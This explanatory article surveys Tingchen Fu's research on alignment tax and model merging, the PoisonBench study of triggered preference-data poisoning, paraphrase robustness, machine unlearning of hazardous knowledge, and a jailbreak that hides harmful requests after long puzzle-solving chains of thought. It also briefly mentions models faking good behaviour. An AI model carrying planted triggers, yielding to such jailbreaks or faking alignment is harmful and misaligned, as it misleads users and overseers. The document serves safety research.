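# Tingchen Fu's research on fine-tuning, machine unlearning and the safety of reasoning models

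## Who is Tingchen Fu, and what has the research covered?

Tingchen Fu researches natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Fu trained at Renmin University of China in Beijing and has published since 2022, always with co-authors. The early papers are about chatbots. Most of the later ones are about large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how they can go wrong: further training can make a model lose some of its knowledge, a saboteur can use the training data to plant behaviour in a model, and long reasoning can weaken a model's refusals.

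### Training and posts

Fu studied for an undergraduate degree at Renmin's School of Information from September 2018 to June 2022, then began a master's at the university's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, advised by Xueliang Zhao and Rui Yan. Fu's homepage gives these dates and lists two internships. From February 2023 to March 2024, Fu worked under Lemao Liu at Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company. From March to July 2024, Fu worked remotely for the University of California San Diego under Julian McAuley.

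The text on Fu's homepage dates from about the middle of 2024, and its newest item is from May 2024. Fu was then looking for a PhD place starting in autumn 2025, but nothing published since makes clear whether Fu found one.

Fu's later affiliations are known mainly from the papers' bylines. According to a footnote in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, March 2025), Fu did that work during an internship at the University of Oxford, which Fu's homepage does not list. The co-author, Fazl Barez, leads Oxford's Technical Safety and Governance Lab, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* profile. In May 2025, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues) still gave Fu's affiliation as Renmin. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues) first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and its current version lists Fu as an independent researcher.

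A search found no current position for Fu. Fu is not listed on the people page of TSG Lab, Barez's group, or among the students and former members of Torr Vision, the Oxford group of another co-author, Philip Torr. A profile under the name *Tingchen Fu* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, lists no employer either. The only evidence of a connection to Oxford is therefore one footnote and the joint papers.

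### The terms behind the papers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Repeating this step produces a reply one token at a time. The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes. They change during training and stay fixed afterward. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they are computed anew for each prompt.

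Fu and Barez write a language model's computation as $f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1 \circ g(x)$. The text $x$ goes through an embedding layer $g$, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and then through $L$ further layers in sequence. The parameters are in $g$ and the $f$s, and the activations are what each layer passes to the next. Fu and various co-authors have intervened both by changing the parameters and by adding something to the activations during the computation.

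Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters on an enormous body of text so that the token that came next becomes more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it still continues text rather than acting as an assistant. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good responses. Preference learning usually comes after it and uses triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a request and $y_w$ is a response that someone preferred to another response, $y_l$.

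In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to learn from such triples. Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model to tell $y_w$ from $y_l$, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It computes a reward from the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to the two responses, and training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$. With either method, data poisoning is possible because the developer usually doesn't fully know where the preferences came from, whether paid annotators or another company's model.

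A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Fu and colleagues' examples include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, both released in 2025. A developer can make a reasoning model by collecting long worked solutions, often from a stronger reasoning model, and fine-tuning on them. A small number of solutions can be enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge. A developer can also skip the worked solutions and apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding it for reaching the right final answer. Developers train many reasoning models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers.

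A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, such as one for help making a weapon. Developers teach refusal largely by example. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal data, which pairs sensitive questions with a stock sentence such as "I don't know". The model may still have the knowledge it withholds, so attackers look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get it to comply anyway.

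Refusal can be measured in a model's activations as well as in its output text. Zhao and colleagues use a technique from Arditi and colleagues (2024), which averages the activations over many harmful instructions and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The difference is called the refusal direction.

### From chatbots to safety

The CSAuthors bibliography lists 22 entries for Tingchen Fu from 2022 to 2025. They cover 21 distinct papers, because the poisoning paper appears as both a preprint and a conference paper. Fu is first author on 11 of them.

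Most of Fu's work from 2022 and 2023 is about dialogue, and much of it deals with the problem that a conversation has many acceptable next lines while a dataset usually records only one. In *There Are a Thousand Hamlets in a Thousand People's Eyes* (2022), Fu and four co-authors had a chatbot choose its background facts to suit the user's personal history. Later that year, *There Is No Standard Answer* introduced a dataset with several valid references for a conversation. *Logic Unveils Truth, While Disguise Obscures It* (2023) dealt with chatbots that pick a reply from a pool of candidates. Training treats the unpicked candidates as wrong, although some are acceptable, and the paper's method looks for these "positives in disguise".

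Other papers from the period focused on efficiency. Abstracts on the ACL Anthology's page for *Tingchen Fu* describe a modular chatbot that outperformed fully supervised models on four datasets with a tenth of the training data, and a dialogue model that ran five times as fast as its strongest competitor with about 22% of the parameters. None of this work is safety research, but it shows an early habit of looking for the source of problems in the training data, which continues in the later work.

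Fu's research subject began to shift during the Tencent internship. In September 2023 Fu was sixth of fifteen authors on *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination, which is output that departs from the user's input, contradicts the model's earlier output, or conflicts with established facts. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published the survey in December 2025. Fu next studied the alignment tax, the loss of knowledge during instruction tuning. In *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024), Fu and four co-authors tentatively attributed this loss to biases in the instruction data and used model merging to counter it.

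In the same year, Fu, McAuley and two others studied how to serve users who want different balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Earlier methods tended to train several models, and needed more as the number of goals and preferences grew. Fu and the co-authors instead write two prompts for each goal, an "expert" one and an adversarial one, and contrast their effects while the model generates its reply. Combining the contrasts for several goals sets the balance without any training. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a North American computational linguistics conference.

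Barez first appears as a co-author in October 2024, on PoisonBench, a benchmark for the sabotage of preference data. The other authors were Torr, Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic, Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh and David Krueger of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. There is no record of how Fu and Barez came to work together. Three more joint papers followed within about a year. The unlearning review of January 2025 examines whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model. *Same Question, Different Words*, in March, presents Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, a training method meant to make a model less sensitive to how a user words a request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, in October, presents a jailbreak that puts a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving.

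Meanwhile, Fu continued separate work with Yafu Li, who had co-written the hallucination survey. In January 2025 they and four others introduced aggregation fine-tuning, which teaches a model to combine several draft answers into one better answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on 64,000 examples, scored higher on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 than a Llama model with 405 billion. Fu and Li also worked together on *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (May 2025), which introduces MathIF, a test of whether reasoning models follow instructions about the form of an answer while solving mathematics problems.

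Barez is not an author of that paper. Fu's two papers on the drawbacks of long reasoning have no other author in common. In one of them, Zhao and colleagues cite the other, the MathIF paper, when they suggest that reasoning models may be open to jailbreaks partly because they follow instructions less well after a long chain of thought.

### Who did what

Six papers bear most directly on safety.

| First appeared | Paper | Later publication | Fu's place in the byline |
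|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Disperse-Then-Merge* | Findings of ACL 2024 | first of 5 |
| October 2024 | PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues | ICML 2025 | first of 6 |
| January 2025 | Unlearning review, Barez and colleagues | none found | second of 19 |
| March 2025 | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, Fu and Barez | EMNLP 2025 | first of 2 |
| May 2025 | MathIF, Fu and colleagues | ACL 2026 | first of 5 |
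| October 2025 | *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao and colleagues | none found | second of 5 |

In this field, the first author has normally done most of the work, but Fu's homepage marks six papers from 2022 and 2023 as joint first authorships, all with Xueliang Zhao. A footnote in PoisonBench names Fu and Barez as the core contributors and contacts. The code for PoisonBench and MathIF is in Fu's own GitHub account, which suggests that Fu built or at least ran much of both. Yafu Li is the corresponding author on MathIF and moved from third to second author in the conference version, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

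Fu contributed to the unlearning review but did not lead it. According to its contribution note, Barez "conceptualized and led the project" and wrote most of the manuscript. Fu and Ameya Prabhu, of the University of Tübingen, contributed substantially to sections 2 and 3 and edited the whole review extensively. Those sections survey what unlearning might do for safety, which methods exist and how to evaluate them. The open problems mentioned in the title are in section 4, for which the note lists no specific contribution from Fu beyond editing. A separate footnote lists everyone in the first and last rows of the long author list, including Fu, as main contributors.

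Fu's role is least clear in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. The second version of the preprint marks Jianli Zhao and Barez as core contributors. The current version has an asterisk beside only Zhao's name and lists Barez as the corresponding author, and the code is in an account that appears to be Zhao's. Fu's contribution may well have been large, but nothing in print describes it.

### In Fu's own name

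Fu has written very little outside the papers. On the homepage, Fu professes to be "a fanatic believer on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Fu does not say there when AGI might arrive or whether it would be dangerous, and a phrase in a student's self-introduction is weak evidence of a considered position on either question.

Fu's homepage lists research interests in the alignment of large language models, training that needs less data and computing power, and the limitations of such models, including social bias, privacy leakage and hallucination. It doesn't list sabotaged training data, dangerous knowledge or jailbreaks, which enter Fu's publications with the Barez papers, a few months after the period the homepage covers.

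Searches by name found no essay, talk or post in which Fu argues for a view about AI safety. Fu's views on the subject are known only through papers, all co-authored.

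## What can go wrong when a language model is fine-tuned?

A model can lose some of its knowledge during fine-tuning even when nobody has tampered with the data. As a model is trained on more example instructions, its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning tend to rise at first, then level off, and then often fall. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, observed this decline, known as the alignment tax, in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

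### Why do the scores fall?

Earlier researchers had mostly blamed falling scores on either poor examples in the instruction data or the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Fu and colleagues tested both ideas on the 7-billion-parameter model. They used an automatic scorer to remove low-quality examples, but the scores still fell. They then mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, which should have helped the model retain what it had learned, but the scores fell again.

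So they looked at what the model was learning late in training. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, and training pushes the loss down. They cut the dataset into ten equal parts, trained on nine of them in turn, and held back the tenth. After each part they compared the drop in loss on the training data with the drop on the held-out data:

$$\frac{\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}}$$

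If the model is learning something that applies to instructions in general, both losses fall together and the ratio is near 1. The ratio began at about 1 and climbed to nearly 20, so by the end the model was mostly getting better at the particular examples it had trained on. Much of the late improvement was on rare words and symbols, which doesn't look like a general skill.

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the model is absorbing quirks of the dataset, which they call "data biases", and that these quirks damage its knowledge. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. A rising ratio is a standard sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. But the ratio also shoots up when the held-out loss stops improving, so a value of 20 needn't mean that the model is learning many quirks. The measurement shows that the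 two problems appear at around the same stage, but it doesn't connect any quirk to a lost MMLU answer.

### Splitting the data and averaging the models

The proposed remedy is to let several models pick up different quirks and then average the models. It has three steps:

1. Split the instruction data into $K$ parts that don't overlap.
2. Fine-tune $K$ copies of the same base model, each on its own part.
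3. Average the copies, parameter by parameter, into one model.

If $\theta_j$ is the value of some parameter in copy $j$, the merged value is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \theta_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j = 1.$$

With four copies and equal weights, each $\alpha_j$ is 0.25. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. Learning to follow instructions raises it by 0.20 in all four copies, and a quirk in one copy's data raises it by another 0.08 in that copy. The four values are then 1.28, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.20, and their average is 1.22. The average includes the full shared increase of 0.20 but only 0.02 of the 0.08 increase caused by the quirk.

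Averaging weakens a quirk found in only one copy but doesn't remove it. If each of the four copies has its own quirk, the merged model has all four at a quarter of their strength. A quirk that all the copies share, such as a stock phrase found throughout the dataset, keeps its full strength. The example is also simpler than a real network, where behaviour doesn't change in proportion to any one parameter. Merging works partly because the copies start from the same base model and so remain fairly similar.

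### How much does merging help?

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 326,154 examples from 11 public datasets, with $K=4$. These are five of the nine benchmarks they used:

| Benchmark | Before tuning | Plain tuning | Split and merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.57 | 18.50 | 20.62 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.96 | 49.74 | 50.43 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.41 | 42.78 | 44.46 |
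| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 17.68 | 18.29 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 24.85 | 25.83 | 29.13 |

The merged model had the best score on eight of the nine, against plain tuning and six other methods. On MT-bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, it scored 5.19, compared with 4.86 for plain tuning. Some of the gains are tiny. The improvement on HumanEval amounts to one more problem solved out of 164.

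They tried six ways of splitting the data to group similar examples together, and none was clearly better than splitting at random. This makes the method easy to use, but it casts doubt on the explanation that the method reduces bias. A random quarter of a large dataset resembles the whole, so all four copies should learn any quirk that runs through the dataset, and averaging them should leave it in place. With a random split, averaging can only dilute what each copy learns from its own individual examples. The method therefore seems to reduce overfitting more than bias in the usual sense.

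Another of their results suggests the same. When they ran all four models and combined the predictions, instead of averaging the parameters, the MMLU score was 50.39, almost identical to the merged model's 50.43. Combining predictions leaves each model's quirks in place. It helps because the models make different mistakes. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, about 17% were missed by only one, and the merged model answered most of those correctly. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the merged model forgot the private quirks, but a majority vote would give much the same pattern. Merging does have a practical advantage, since running four models takes four times as much computation.

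### Was there a tax to remove?

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score before alignment training minus its score afterward. The main experiment found no tax by this definition, since plain tuning beat the untuned model on all nine benchmarks, including a gain of 3.78 points on MMLU. Fu and colleagues instead set out to fix a drop in scores from a peak earlier in training. A developer could avoid some of that drop by stopping sooner. The main comparison doesn't include a model stopped at its peak, so it's hard to tell how much merging adds beyond stopping at the right time.

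Baichuan-2-7b, a Chinese base model, is a better test because plain tuning lowered its MMLU score, from 54.33 to 52.18. Splitting and merging brought the score back to 53.92, recovering about four fifths of the loss. Mistral-7b lost about half a point on MMLU with plain tuning and recovered all of it with merging.

The method needs a reasonable amount of data. With LIMA, a set of only 1,000 examples, merging lowered the MMLU score slightly, from 46.70 to 46.25, though it improved results on three other benchmarks. The experiments also relied on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Fu and colleagues did not test preference learning or full fine-tuning, which can change a model much more than LoRA does.

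Average scores can also hide a loss. A model that forgets 50 answers and learns 50 others has the same score as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the individual questions that a model got right before training and wrong after it. (Ameya Prabhu, one of Fu's co-authors on the unlearning review, co-supervised the work.) They then subtracted the flips that lucky guessing would cause. With $k$ answer options and accuracies $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$, the expected share is

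$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}).$$

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, guessing alone would change 3% of its answers from right to wrong. After correcting for guessing, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. Llama-2 could have had similar losses despite its gain of 3.78 points.

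### Later explanations

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to how much fine-tuning changes a model. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model, measured on the new task. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the probabilities that the two models give to possible answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates itself, which favours solutions close to what the model already does, while supervised fine-tuning can move it arbitrarily far from the base model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning.

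A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which sets how large a change each training step makes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can prevent much of the damage from fine-tuning on a specialist subject. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) likewise reports that larger learning rates caused substantial drops in Llama-3.1-8B's earlier abilities, although they could also improve the new skill. These findings don't refute the idea of dataset quirks, but the pilot study can't separate the two explanations. Training on more examples gave the model more quirks to learn and more steps to drift from its starting point. Splitting the data reduces both, since each copy is trained on only a quarter of it.

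The style of the training answers also matters, at least for long reasoning. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes experiments that trained one model on another's answers to general chat questions. Scores on MMLU mostly held up, but some models got much worse at mathematics problems that need many steps. Answers from stronger models also did harm, so weak teachers don't fully explain the loss. General damage to the parameters doesn't fully explain it either, because when the training data tied the borrowed answers to a label in the prompt, the model lost ability only under that label. The experimenters tentatively conclude that the model had adopted a style of reasoning it was bad at using. A little training on its own earlier answers usually restored most of the lost ability. Full fine-tuning gave broadly similar results, though one Llama model recovered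 less well.

This is fairly close to Fu's hypothesis, since a borrowed style is a kind of dataset quirk. But it suggests that much of the ability that seems lost is still in the model. The size of the problem also varies greatly with the training. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities such as instruction-following by an average of 33.2 percentage points, far more than in any of the 2024 experiments.

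### Does merging hold up?

The results on merging are mixed, partly because researchers merge different things. Fu and colleagues averaged several models tuned on different data. In the closest later comparison, *MergeBench* (2025), merged specialist models kept more of the base model's knowledge than one model trained on all the tasks together. *MergeBench* suggests that the single model may have overfitted, which fits the results from random splitting.

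Others average a tuned model with its base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to fix both overconfidence and lost accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In Gemma-3-12B, instruction tuning lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised the calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. Averaging restored part of the calibration, and at both 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best mixture was over 4 points more accurate than the tuned model. However, toxic output increased as the mixture moved toward the base model, which has not had full safety training.

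Harmon and colleagues got worse results from the same kind of merging. Mixing in even a small share of the base model made two of their three models worse. They suggest that merging only two models may not be enough, or that the tuned models had moved too far from the base. They find the second explanation plausible for heavily trained reasoning and coding models, but didn't test it. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes merging to recover lost skills as a common practice that researchers have perhaps studied less systematically than other uses. Averaging takes so little compute that it is worth trying, but a developer would have to check the result each time, including for safety.

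### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

PoisonBench is about quirks planted deliberately in preference data, unlike the accidental ones in instruction data. Fu and colleagues tested 22 models in eight scenarios. In four, the saboteur wanted the model to keep mentioning a particular company or political topic. In the other four, the saboteur wanted to make its answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The planted behaviour was meant to appear only when the user's message contained a certain cue. Altering 3% of the data was often enough to plant the mentions, and altering 5% was often enough to worsen the answers. Without the cue, most of the poisoned models behaved almost normally.

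Vulnerability varied widely between models. The benchmark's overall score combines how strongly the planted behaviour appears with how well it stays hidden otherwise, and a higher score means a more successful attack. For planted mentions, scores ranged from 0.67 for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.34 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable. Qwen-2.5 scored 30.76 with 7 billion parameters, 78.18 with 14 billion and 53.97 with 32 billion. In attacks meant to degrade the answers, the Qwen-2.5 scores rose with every increase in size, from 16.12 for the smallest model to 33.12 for the largest. Helpfulness and instruction-following suffered much more than truthfulness and honesty.

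The training method made some difference. In one Llama model, IPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, reduced the average success of answer-degrading attacks from 29.96 to 22.69. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because IPO overfits less.

They also varied the poisoned share and found a log-linear relationship: the logarithm of how often the planted content appears rises in a straight line with the share $r$. For one model and target, the fit was

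$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by about four. By Fu and colleagues' equation, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency by only about 15%, which gives little support to their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

But the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect in pretraining on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. PoisonBench couldn't have detected this, because its tests of the poisoned share used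 one dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share. If the effect depends on the number, a developer can't reduce the threat by collecting more clean data. Good test results don't rule out poisoning either. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that poisoned data can raise a model's benchmark scores while planting hidden behaviour.

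### Steadier answers to reworded questions

A model can also be unreliable without sabotage, because its answers depend too much on how a user phrases a question. Fu and Barez measured this on RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. For some requests, a reward model scored Llama-2-13b-chat's best answer at least twice as high as its worst. Paraphrases that led to the worst answers tended to produce activations further from those of the original request, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

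Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, uses this distance to train against bad paraphrases without having to write them. It adds an adjustment $\delta(x)$ to the activations for a request $x$, as a stand-in for rewording it. Training then alternates between two loops. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for the largest adjustment that barely changes the loss on the correct answer:

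$$\max_{\delta(x)} \|\delta(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_{\delta(x)} - J_0| \le \epsilon.$$

$J_0$ is the ordinary loss and $J_{\delta(x)}$ is the loss with the adjustment. The limit $\epsilon$ is meant to preserve the meaning, on the assumption that a fair paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much harder to predict. A penalty enforces the limit by growing when the adjustment breaks it. The outer loop then freezes the adjustment and changes the model's parameters to reduce $J_{\delta(x)}$. Fu and Barez mix this with ordinary fine-tuning on some of the examples.

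The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to GPT-4's. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the new training raised the win rate on each request's worst paraphrase from 1.44% to 1.99% for Llama-3-8b and from 0.01% to 1.59% for Mistral-7b. For Llama-2-13b, tested on only 40 requests, it rose from 0.04% to 4.01%. These gains are small and may be partly noise, since the method scored 4.98% on Llama-3-8b in a separate experiment in the same paper. A simpler approach, training the model to respond alike to different paraphrases, reached 3.09% on that model's worst cases, although its average across paraphrases was lower. Even after the new training, Llama-3-8b won 49.79% of the time with the best wording of each request and 1.99% with the worst.

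## Can a dangerous ability be removed from a trained model?

In machine unlearning, a developer tries to change a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows some chosen knowledge, such as a customer's private details or the biology of dangerous viruses. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model forget things, but by accident. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a January 2025 review, Barez, Fu and colleagues assess how much unlearning can do for safety. They ran no experiments, so their claims depend on the work they cite and their own reasoning.

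Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning suits the removal of identifiable data. Someone who asks a company to delete personal details under European privacy law can point to the relevant records. Even this fit is imperfect, because the law treats data as either deleted or not, while current checks give only a probability that it has been removed from a model. The ability to break into computers doesn't correspond to any such set of records. The researchers conclude that unlearning can't control capabilities by itself and should be one safeguard among several. They also see other possible uses, such as removing information about a model's own training so that it would be less able to fake good behaviour.

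### Three ways to make a model forget

The developer starts with a forget corpus, a set of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. After unlearning, the model should neither show nor retain anything in the corpus, and it should do as well as before on everything unrelated. Showing and retaining are tested separately because a model can retain knowledge without showing it, for example by refusing to answer.

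The most direct method is gradient ascent. Training normally lowers a model's loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it. On the forget corpus $\mathcal{D}_f$, the developer maximizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\,\log \mathcal{M}(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $y$ after text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the corpus. If the model gives the true continuation a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep changing the parameters long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. Those parameters also do other work, and Barez and colleagues list "catastrophic collapse" among the method's failings. Developers therefore often add a term that keeps the model close to the original on other text, or they change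 only the parameters most closely tied to the target.

Representation misdirection targets the activations instead of the output. The developer trains the model so that, partway through the computation, its activations for hazardous text look like random noise. Later layers then have little to work with. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_f)-u\|^2 + \|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|^2.$$

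Here $h$ gives the activations at a chosen layer, $h_0$ gives those of the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random vector. The first term pushes the activations for a text to forget, $x_f$, towards the random vector. The second keeps the activations for a text to retain, $x_r$, close to their original values. This method tends to preserve general performance, but much of the hazardous knowledge may remain in the model. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis by Andy Arditi, who found that much of the effect comes from noise that the model injects when it detects a hazardous subject.

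For the task-vector method, the developer first makes the problem worse by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the unwanted material. The difference between the copy's parameters, $\theta_f$, and the original ones, $\theta$, is the task vector. The developer subtracts it from the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (\theta_f - \theta).$$

Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in the original model and 2.6 in the copy. The task vector for that parameter is 0.6, and subtracting it from the original value gives 1.4. Model merging uses the same kind of parameter arithmetic. Subtracting the vector assumes that an equal step in the opposite direction removes the knowledge that the first step added. This is only roughly true of a neural network, and the results are sensitive to settings such as how much of the vector to subtract.

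Other methods edit particular neurons or activations, train the model against simulated attacks, fine-tune it on refusals or altered facts, or tell it in the prompt not to use the knowledge.

### How would a developer know it had worked?

Barez and colleagues give five dimensions for judging an unlearning method:

| Dimension | What a developer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Generalizability | Has the model also forgotten the material when a user words it differently? |
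| Locality | Are its harmless abilities intact? |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing power does the method need? |
| Robustness to attack | Can an outsider work out from the model what the deleted data contained? |
| Robustness to relearning | How hard is it to restore the knowledge? |

They consider simple scores on these dimensions inadequate when safety depends on the result, and call for tests in which people actively try to recover the knowledge. Even measuring what a model knows can be difficult. WMDP-Bio is a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

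### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

The review's main argument against relying on unlearning is that removing specific knowledge may not remove a capability. A fact is often fairly localized in a model, while a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together and is spread through the parameters. A model may therefore be able to rebuild a capability from harmless parts. For instance, after unlearning particular security exploits, a model might derive them again from basic programming concepts.

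Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has unlearned weapons-related chemistry "may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect". They call this an observation but cite no experiment in which it happened, so it is a conjecture, as is most of what they write about models recombining harmless knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues later ran a partial test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the text before pretraining to keep hazardous knowledge out. A list of telltale terms flagged about 8% of the documents. The stricter of their two filters dropped every flagged document, and the milder one used a small classifier to let some back in during the last stage of training. On a version of the WMDP-Bio test in which a model couldn't compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

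These models evidently couldn't fill in the missing facts from ordinary biology. But the test measured recall, and the models were too weak to work out much by reasoning. If a more capable model can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge, that is as much a problem for filtering as for unlearning. Tests on models of this size can't show whether it can.

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it uses the same skills as everyday programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the general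 coding tasks.

Removing the material reduced the improvement over the earlier Kimi K3 by only about a sixth. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to the Kimi blog, so this was neither unlearning nor filtering from the start, and the model would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Some of the remaining 81% may come from that pretraining and some from general coding skill, and the comparison can't separate them. The AI company Cognition, which also builds on Kimi K3, had a similar result. It trained its coding model SWE-2.1 for general intelligence and long tasks, and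 the score on a hacking test, ExploitGym, rose from the previous version's 12.1% to 27.3%, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). At least for hacking, these two cases are better evidence for the review's point about capabilities than anything it cites.

### What removal costs when it works

A detailed account of a software flaw helps attackers exploit it and defenders fix it, so deleting that knowledge from a model takes it away from both. Barez and colleagues therefore think dual-use knowledge needs access controls that depend on context. This point needs little experimental support because it follows from the meaning of "dual-use". Moonshot used a similar argument to justify releasing a model that was still good at hacking, saying that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

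Filtering may get around the problem for companies that keep their models on their own servers. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness in a downloadable model, because anyone can supply the information. But a company that controls access could connect a filtered model to a library of such information that only trusted users can use.

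Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge can impair a model's own safety judgement. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws might fail to recognize and avoid them in a new setting. They cite earlier work for the general dilemma, but this example is hypothetical.

The later evidence on this is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than those trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies to broad tendencies, such as going along with harmful requests, but not to precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. If so, a developer could remove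 a narrow set of facts about viruses with little risk of making the model easier to attack. Security knowledge is harder to classify, since spotting a flaw takes both facts and judgement.

### Is the knowledge gone or only masked?

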